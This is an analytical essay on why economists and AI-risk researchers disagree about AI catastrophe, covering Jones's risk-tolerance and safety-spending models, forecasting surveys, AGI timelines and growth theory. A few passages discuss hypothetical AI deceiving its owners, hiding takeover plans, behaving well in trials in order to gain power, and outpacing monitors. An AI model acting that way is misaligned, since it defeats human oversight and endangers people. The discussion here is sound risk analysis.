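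Hanson also proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. When an AI harmed someone, courts would multiply the damages for each warning sign in the case, such as the AI having deceived its owners or resisted their control. Insurers would then charge reckless developers more, long before any disaster.

In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a software developer replying to Hanson's defenders doubts that owners would watch their AI so closely. Technology companies catch the bugs that affect payments, because they measure payments closely, but they miss plenty of others. A superintelligence planning a takeover would also have no reason to let its owner's revenue dip before it succeeded.

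Andrew Leigh makes an economist's version of the objection in a lecture on human extinction published by the Australian Treasury. Insurers can price cover for house fires because long records show an annual chance of about 1 in 300. They have no such records for human extinction, and people who haven't been born can't buy insurance or sue for damages. A country that pays for safety also protects every other country for free, so each has a reason to wait for others to act first. A company keeps much of the profit from a more capable system but only a little of the benefit from a safer one. For these reasons, Leigh expects capability to advance faster than defences.

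Hanson's liability rule partly addresses this because it imposes liability for small harms that resemble the large one. It would help much less with a system that caused no small harms because it was waiting to cause the large one.

### Intelligence and power

Economists who think about production tend to see intelligence as one input among many. Cowen observes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that adding intelligence to an economy doesn't raise output dramatically. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, who raise the possibility that the number of possible discoveries is limited, and that better researchers could not increase it.

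The wage evidence covers only the narrow range of human ability, an objection Cowen anticipates. It also compares individuals, whereas AI developers can run many copies of one system. In *AI 2027*, the AI does not have to seize physical resources early on, because people give them to it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools under human control. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and getting those products adopted, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

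They argue that safety limits how quickly AI is adopted in high-stakes work. Their example is a sepsis-prediction program made by the medical-software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it looked accurate partly because doctors had already spotted the infection.

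Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI-risk argument focuses on intelligence when it should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people have always used tools to increase their own power, and can limit an AI's power with familiar measures such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. In their view, an AI that took its instructions disastrously literally would never be given important work, because it would first have to prove itself in smaller jobs.

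The obvious problem with such trials is deception, since a system that behaved well in small jobs in order to get bigger ones would pass them all. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on with better tests and independent monitors. They may be right, but their view assumes that the monitors keep up with the systems they monitor, which AI-risk researchers doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of catastrophe. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, and recommend precautions that would help in many possible futures. They also warn against confining powerful AI to a few developers, because this would create single points of failure.

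### Base rates and agnosticism

Nothing has ever killed all of humanity, so forecasters who start from history begin with a very low probability. How low depends heavily on the period they count. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard starting point when an event has not happened in *n* years, puts its chance in the following year at 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, which gives about 0.0003%. Counting only the 81 years that nuclear weapons have existed gives 1.2%, slightly more than the annual rate that Hubinger's forecast implies. For AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, *n* is zero and the rule gives 50%, which reflects only the lack of data. The historical record also could not include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

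Bioterrorism is a more concrete example. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in all. On that record the danger looks tiny. But Leigh thinks the attackers failed because they lacked skills that AI might supply. If so, the record is a poor guide to the next fifty years, because a base rate is reliable only if its causes stay the same.

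Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues from history that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, including the ones where AI kills everyone. He also thinks that long discussion of the future makes people gloomier than they should be, because destruction is easier to describe than how the parts of a complicated future would fit together. He is not hostile to alignment research and has funded some of it.

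This reasoning concludes that things will probably be fine because nobody can know what will happen. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, called it the "safe uncertainty fallacy." Catastrophe also covers many scenarios, so each detailed one can be unlikely without catastrophe as a whole being unlikely. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* makes a related point about nuclear power. People could not have predicted what it would do to society, but an engineer can look at a reactor design and see that it might melt down.

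Cowen doubts that there was ever a safe option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. In his view, someone who declines AI still faces radical uncertainty, but without AI's benefits. This argument supports going ahead with AI even if the risk is real, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

### The demand for a model

In 2023 Cowen complained that after some twenty years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a model of existential risk from AI. He wanted worried researchers to write down their assumptions so that others could attack them, as economists and climate scientists do, and he thought that long essays piling one argument on another mostly raised the level of anxiety. More recently he has challenged them to make forecasts that an investor could use, according to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick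 in A.I.*

Others have made similar complaints. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say they want to engage with their critics but can find no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites those critics. The three have an interest in the matter because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating human labour. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that when there are too many strands to keep track of, it is easier to make up a number.

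Cowen's complaint was too sweeping even in 2023. Carlsmith had already published his six steps with a probability for each, and other researchers had modelled how much computing power human-level AI would need and how quickly AI might then speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project has since published its timeline models, and outsiders have criticised them in detail. Cowen took one critique as evidence that the project should have submitted its work to a journal. The project's defenders pointed out that the critique had not gone through a journal either.

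Most of these models are about timing, so Cowen still has a point on the question of whether advanced AI would turn against people. But the same criticism applies to him. He calls his half a percentage point of growth "very much a guess", and he has no model that leads from slow growth to a low probability of extinction. Caplan, the third George Mason economist in this debate, gives even less support for his view. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) scoffs at the idea of AI-driven extinction without giving reasons. He infers that "doomers" don't quite believe it either, because none he has met is borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. That might count against someone who is certain of doom by 2030, but someone who thinks there is a 10% risk over a decade would still see a 90% chance of having to repay the loan.

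### Economists on the other side

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia moved his research from financial crises to AI in 2015. In Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he agrees with the sceptics that AI is not yet visible in the figures for growth, productivity or unemployment. But his latest paper finds that full automation of AI research could set off an explosion in growth in as little as three years. He thinks the result could be close to utopian if AI is well aligned, and disastrous on a scale that is hard to imagine if it is not. Korinek now also leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, so he is no longer a complete outsider, although he changed fields long before he took that job.

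Philip Trammell, an economist who studies growth and existential risk, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have studied whether faster growth makes humanity less safe. As Leigh summarises their 2026 paper, new technology creates dangers, but it also makes people richer and better able to protect themselves. A society that stopped growing while its technology was dangerous would remain at risk, and at a constant hazard rate it would eventually suffer a catastrophe. Faster growth might shorten the dangerous period. Whether it lowers the total risk depends on how growth affects protection, so economics alone doesn't establish whether growth is safe or dangerous.

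Leigh accepts much of the AI-risk argument. He calls advanced AI probably the most dangerous technology humanity has created. He uses Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, of which unaligned AI accounts for about ten percentage points. He wants economists to ask how any frontier technology affects the hazard rate as well as productivity. He draws on Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in which people would, under some assumptions, prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

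Acemoglu forecasts low growth from AI but is still concerned about its dangers. Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when some of its harms are irreversible.

### How much risk is worth taking

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has done the most influential work on AI and extinction. He asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. He assumes that risk in his model rather than estimating it, and describes the values he tries as "completely made up".

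Suppose that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* while it runs, and that in each year of use it has a probability δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). Jones simplifies by treating all the growth and all the danger as if they came at once, after which any survivors keep the higher consumption for ever. Society then chooses *T* to make

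e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

as large as possible, where *u*(*c*) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consumption *c*, and being dead counts as zero.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value to a person of one more year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates it by dividing *u*(*c*) by *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. For an average American, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. As people grow richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose and additional goods do less for them. Once *v* reaches *g*/δ, society should switch the AI off.

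How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a number γ. When γ is 1, known as log utility, someone twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar. When γ is 2, they get a quarter as much. Jones sets growth at 10% a year and the extinction risk at 1% a year, so the stopping point is *v* = 10. If today's consumption is 1, the two cases work out as follows:

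- With log utility, *v* = 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction over those years adds up to 33%.
- With γ = 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

If the risk is 2% a year instead, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start running the AI. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, and Hubinger's minimum of about 1.05% is below that. In this model, a society that accepted his figure and expected 10% growth would run the AI for about 35 years if it had log utility and for about four years if γ were 2.

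Jones also built a richer version, in which the danger is a single gamble at the moment of adoption and the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI. It gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost log utility (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
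| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. With γ = 1.01, that limit is far above what people have now, so infinite wealth would still be a huge gain. With γ at 2 or 3, people today are already close to the limit, so infinite wealth is only slightly better than very fast growth and raises the acceptable risk only a little. By contrast, halving the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and people can weigh the years of life gained directly against the years put at risk.

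The last column gives the results least favorable to slowing AI down, but they depend on a questionable assumption. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the table allows. Giving future generations more weight, by discounting the future less, can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 3 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 0.9% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises to 91% if AI halves it, because future people would live longer too.

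Support for rapid AI development is poor evidence that someone thinks the risk is low. An economist who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone could still favour building it, and another who puts the chance at 3% could want development to stop.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that AI is coming and examines how much safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The paper compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

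How much society should spend also depends on whether spending would reduce the risk. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, half of which can't be removed. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. Nobody knows the right inputs, so he also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

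Gilson (2026) reports that Jones is not a "doomer" and sees no need to be one, since even a 1% probability of catastrophe justifies "economically large and meaningful" action. Spending at least 1% of American GDP would mean more than $310 billion a year. The least certain part of the estimate is how effective the spending would be, because nobody has tried to spend nearly that much on AI safety and there may be too few researchers or good projects to use the money.

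The probability of catastrophe affects the best level of spending most when it is very low. With Jones's other central assumptions unchanged, the best level drops to zero once the risk over the decade falls below roughly 0.3%. The sceptics in the FRI project, who gave existential catastrophe from AI a 0.12% chance by 2100, are below that threshold, so they could refuse to pay without contradicting their forecast. Above the threshold, differences in the probability matter less. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending by about half, from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP.

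## How much of the dispute is about the speed of AI progress

A simple explanation for the gap in forecasts is that economists expect AI to improve more slowly than AI-risk researchers do. Someone who thinks AI will still only help with office work in 2040 has no reason to forecast a takeover or an economic boom, even if they accept every other step of the AI-risk argument. If this explanation were right, the dispute should shrink as new systems arrive, because everyone could see whose expectations about AI progress had been wrong.

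### What the growth models assume

Among economists, Cunningham (2025) argues most directly for this view, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Cunningham collected 14 estimates of AI's effect on growth. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are much higher, with growth of about 18% a year in a model by Anton Korinek and his co-author Suh and 30% in one from the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham also compares economists with AI insiders, some of whom expect very fast growth, and concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

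The models' inputs fit this conclusion well. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that automation cuts the labour cost of each by 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so total factor productivity (TFP, or output per combined unit of labour and capital) rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. Korinek and Suh get their 18% by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years.

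Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of what GPT-4, a model released in 2023, could do. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) criticizes most academic growth forecasts for assuming that AI capabilities will not improve further. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* likewise starts with the question of which jobs AI can automate when it explains why Acemoglu and Korinek differ.

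But modelers don't necessarily believe their assumptions. Korinek and Suh also ran a business-as-usual scenario in which there are always harder tasks left for AI to learn. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, says he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The compendium therefore can't settle whether economists and AI insiders really disagree about AI. Settling that requires asking the same people about both AI progress and the economy.

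### Asking the same people about both

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for the end of 2030:

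- **Slow:** AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can review a research literature as well as a capable doctoral student. People still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days and replace nearly all of a company's customer-service staff. Robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
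- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer can outperform AI. A single AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film contract, and a household robot can fix the plumbing while it does the dishes.

These descriptions concern what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it.

Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, so on this measure economists do not expect slower progress. The average economist gave 61% (47% for moderate and 14% for rapid), leaving 39% for slow progress. The AI experts' combined figure was 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper. Superforecasters gave 55% and the public 59%.

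The median economist nevertheless forecast American growth of 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, close to the recent five-year average of 2.4%. Assuming the rapid scenario, their median forecast for 2045–2049 rose to 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%, while AI experts forecast 5.3%. The economists' rapid-scenario forecast would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than their main forecast would, but America grew faster than 3.5% a year from 1951 to 1973. To explain their forecasts, the economists mostly cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips.

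An economist who became certain of rapid progress would add about one percentage point to their growth forecast for the late 2040s. If they also came to share the AI experts' view of how such systems would affect the economy, they would add nearly two more points.

LEAP put a shorter version of the survey to its own panel in February 2026, and the answers fit Cunningham's explanation even less well. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030. LEAP's computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely, at 15%, but expected growth of 5% a year up to 2030 if it happened, compared with the economists' 3%.

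### Separating speed from effects

Karger and colleagues also calculated how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement about AI progress and how much from disagreement about its effects. They used a variance decomposition, which splits the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts that add up to it. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't.

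Averaging the two forecasts gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Pooled growth is 7.6% if rapid progress happens and 2.24% if it doesn't. The 7.6% is closer to A's figure because A gives rapid progress four times as much probability.

If both forecasters use the pooled growth figures but keep their own probabilities, only their disagreement about speed remains. A expects growth of 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24, or 4.38%, and B expects 2.78%. Each is about 0.804 points from their average, so the variance is 0.804², or about 0.65.

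Holding the scenario fixed isolates disagreement about effects. A and B differ by 2 points if progress is rapid and by 0.4 points if it isn't. Weighted by how likely each scenario is, these differences give a variance of about 0.19. The rest of the total, which is 6.05, is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and how fast the economy would grow in it.

Speed is therefore the larger disagreement in the example, by more than three to one. The economists' real forecasts come out the other way:

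| Share of the variance in GDP growth forecasts | Example | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the speed of AI progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |

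Among economists, disagreement about the effects of AI progress accounts for roughly fifty times as much of the variance in forecasts for 2030 as disagreement about its speed. The pattern is similar for employment and wealth inequality. Economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts is larger than either disagreement, so most of them are much less sure than a median of 2.5% suggests.

Forecasts also differ more within each profession than between the two. Assuming rapid AI progress, the middle half of economists forecast growth between 2.9% and 4.5% for 2025–2029, a spread of 1.6 percentage points. The medians for economists and AI experts were 0.4 points apart.

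The share for speed is tiny partly because the economists expect even rapid AI progress to add little growth. The share depends on how much their probabilities for rapid progress vary, multiplied by how much growth they think it would add. The published figures imply that the probabilities vary by about 8 percentage points and that the added growth up to 2030 is about one point, so disagreement about speed moves a typical forecast by less than a tenth of a point. If economists thought rapid AI progress would add 15 points, the same spread would move their forecasts by more than a full point. The finding is therefore good evidence about people who expect modest effects, but it doesn't show that speed would stay unimportant to someone who accepted Korinek and Suh's 18%.

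### How far the survey can be trusted

The calculation also counts some disagreement about speed as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress appear to agree about speed. This probably matters little for 2030, because the median growth forecasts for those scenarios are 0.6 percentage points apart. If the economists' probabilities for slow progress vary by about 30 percentage points, the misclassified disagreement is around 1.5% of the total variance.

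The problem may be larger for 2050, because the scenarios stop in 2030. One economist in the survey expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 no matter how slowly it had developed before 2030. If two people disagree about whether this will happen in 2032 or 2048, their disagreement is about AI, but the calculation would count it as one about economics. Respondents may also have pictured the same scenario differently. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, since those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics.

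They also capped growth at 10% a year in this analysis so that a few extreme answers could not dominate it, although some AI experts forecast well above that. They excluded people whose forecasts were mathematically inconsistent, which for growth up to 2030 meant about 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI experts. People could fail this check by giving rapid progress a high probability but not allowing enough for it in their overall growth forecast, so the exclusions may have removed some of those most confident about rapid AI progress.

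The sample is a bigger worry. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though Karger and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for this. Only two of these economists came from the group of famous economists they had tried to recruit. AI-risk researchers were not a separate group. The website prominently displayed past growth, which could have pulled everyone's forecasts towards it. Respondents also saw an earlier expert panel's average answers to a similar question about the scenarios, which may be one reason the groups' probabilities are so close.

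The 14% for rapid progress is the forecast probability that a panel of experts in 2030 will choose that scenario more often than any other as the best match for the world. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an earlier LEAP survey after readers pointed out that predicting a panel's answers differs from giving one's own probability.

The survey measured growth, jobs and wealth, so it cannot show directly whether economists and AI-risk researchers disagree about catastrophe for the same reasons they disagree about those outcomes. But one of its instructions allows a rough upper limit on how likely the economists thought extinction was. Respondents who thought a question might become meaningless, for instance because human economic activity had ceased, were told to enter growth of −100% at the affected percentiles. Anyone who thought extinction before 2050 was more than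 10% likely should therefore have entered −100% as their 10th percentile. One superforecaster did, citing a 40% chance of extinction if AGI is developed. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist entered 1.0% and the median AI expert 2.3%.

So if they followed the instruction, at least half of each group implicitly put the probability of extinction by 2050 at no more than 10% in the rapid scenario. This is the closest thing to a poll of economists on the subject, but it is crude, because an economist who put the risk at 8% and one who put it at 0.01% could have given identical answers, and because an economy can keep growing after people have lost control of it.

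### The scenarios and the AI of late 2026

In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by December 2026, four years before the scenarios' date, it was already doing so routinely in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The rapid scenario requires further advances, such as materials that revolutionise energy storage, which somebody has to make and test.

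Office work and programming are harder to match to a scenario. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which puts them at least at the level of the slow scenario. In the moderate scenario, they do nearly all five-day jobs as reliably as a professional. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

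Robots are further behind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That resembles the repetitive factory work in the slow scenario. The moderate scenario requires a robot that can walk into any American home and unload the dishwasher as fast and reliably as most people.

Most economists in the survey answered before much of this happened, and someone answering now might reasonably give slow progress very little probability. By the economists' own figures, that would change the growth forecast only a little. Their median forecasts for growth up to 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighted by the scenarios' average probabilities, these come to about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Ruling out the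 slow scenario and sharing its probability proportionally between the other two gives about 2.8%.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress on a narrower measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. The median expert had expected horizons of eight hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. These measurements are less certain for longer tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks described in METR's *Time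 Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more.

### Why dates for AGI differ so much

In the same LEAP survey, the median expert put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it does arrive by then, gave 2050 as the median year. Three months earlier, the median AI-safety leader had said 2033. The groups were answering different questions:

| Who answered | What counts as the milestone | Median year | Source |
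|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A commercially available AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
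| 59 AI-safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 | Survey before the Summit on Existential Security |
| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 2047 | Karger and colleagues |

The word "every" makes the LEAP milestone demanding, because the date depends on the occupation that AI takes longest to master. An AI that outperformed top lawyers, accountants and engineers would still fail if it could not match top diplomats. It must also be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Under the safety leaders' definition, AI can fail at almost a tenth of jobs, needs only to outperform ordinary workers, and qualifies if developers could build it, even if nobody has deployed it.

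The LEAP date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. On that condition, the experts' quartiles were 2039 and 2065. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' unconditional median would fall in the late 2050s. Their gap with the safety leaders is therefore wider than the gap between the headline years.

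LEAP's answers show how much the wording matters. In February, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The experts' later answers imply about the same chance of AGI by 2039, nine years later. Choosing the closest of three descriptions is a looser test than checking every occupation, though the rapid scenario should be harder to reach if taken literally, since it includes extremely capable robots as well as AI that surpasses the best human workers.

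Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap, because the safety leaders' definition of AGI is stricter in some ways. It requires AI that can do physical work and costs less than people, while LEAP's allows AI that costs five times as much as people. Several leaders said they would have given earlier dates if AGI only had to do computer-based jobs. Some of the difference must also come from who chooses to work in AI safety.

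But early dates also appear outside that field. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032. The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier still, partly because Lifland and colleagues forecast an Automated Coder, which only has to replace programmers.

### Speed and the probability of catastrophe

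AI-safety leaders seem to expect faster progress than the broader expert panel, so Cunningham's explanation partly fits them. But their AGI dates only weakly predict how worried they are. Across the 59 leaders, the correlation between the year they gave for AGI and their probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was −0.25. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but a straight-line relationship with timing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates (the square of the correlation).

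Speed has a clearer effect on the LEAP experts' forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Speed had a much smaller proportional effect on economists' growth forecasts. An expert who gave the median answers and then became certain of rapid progress would still put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, well below the safety leaders' 25%, though that figure covers more outcomes and causes.

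## Whether capable AI would bring explosive economic growth

People who agree on how capable AI will become can still disagree about growth by a factor of five. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, while Korinek and Suh's model gives about 18% if AI can do every task. Under standard growth theory, growth could reach double digits if machines take over nearly everything people do, or stay close to 3% if some essential human work remains and holds back the rest.

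Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak. Comparing with the previous peak means that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. An economy growing 30% a year doubles about every 2.6 years. Other writers argue about lower thresholds, often 10% or 15%.

### Machines that replace workers

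Economists often write output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α),

where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and computers), *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology and α is about a third. If a country doubles its capital but has no more workers, output rises by only about 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26), and it now has twice as many machines to maintain. These diminishing returns are why growth in income per person has depended on better technology in the long run.

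AI and robots that could do all human work would remove the limit, because investment could then increase both capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start with the extreme case where machines are perfect substitutes for people. Output is then *AK* + *BL*, where *A* is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially even without new ideas. If *A* also keeps increasing, the growth rate rises with it.

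Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In one of their models, technology stays the same and society invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as the average American worker and *s* is the share of output that society saves. They put *c* at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, and Western countries have saved that much before. At $50,000 the required rate is 46%, and at $150,000 society would have to invest everything it produced. The guess about the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, also mentions the unknown cost of robot bodies and the possibility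 that demand would push up chip prices.

Growth could be very fast even with limited natural resources. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if resources have a fixed 5% share of the economy and machines can do everything else, long-run growth is the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1% a year then gives growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% if machines' share is a third, as it was before AI. Resources could slow growth much more if their share rose as everything else became abundant, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon.

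These results depend on AI replacing workers, and AI that only helps them raises growth less. In RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, simulated economies with autonomous AI agents grew a median of 2.6 percentage points a year faster than those with AI tools. The simulations assume that the safety problems of autonomous agents have been solved.

### Machines that do research

Automated research adds a second feedback loop. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for more research, and the research improves technology again. Ideas get harder to find, which weakens the loop. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually improves after research effort rises permanently by 1%. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated *r* at about a third for the American economy, so doubling the number of researchers would eventually improve technology by about 26%.

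If society can use its output to buy both machines and research, growth accelerates without limit when

*r* + α > 1.

To see why, suppose output doubles and society doubles its investment in machines and research. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^α, and doubling the research eventually multiplies it by 2^*r*. If α + *r* is more than 1, each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling. With *r* at a third, machines must account for more than two-thirds of production. Automating only research gives a sum of about two-thirds, so growth does not explode. Automating production as well raises α to 1, and doubling every input then multiplies output by about 2.5.

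The condition assumes that people and machines can replace each other fairly easily in production. If they can't, Trammell and Korinek find that automated research alone causes explosive growth only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is one third, automated research only raises long-run growth per person from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it.

But *r* may be higher when machines do the research. Bloom and colleagues' figure might be low partly because researchers' average ability fell as the profession expanded, whereas an AI company could copy its best researcher as often as it liked. Correcting for the fall in ability gives an *r* of about three-fifths. Trammell and Korinek also calculate an *r* of around 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, although both figures may credit these industries with ideas that came from elsewhere. They estimate that the Nvidia chips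 in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

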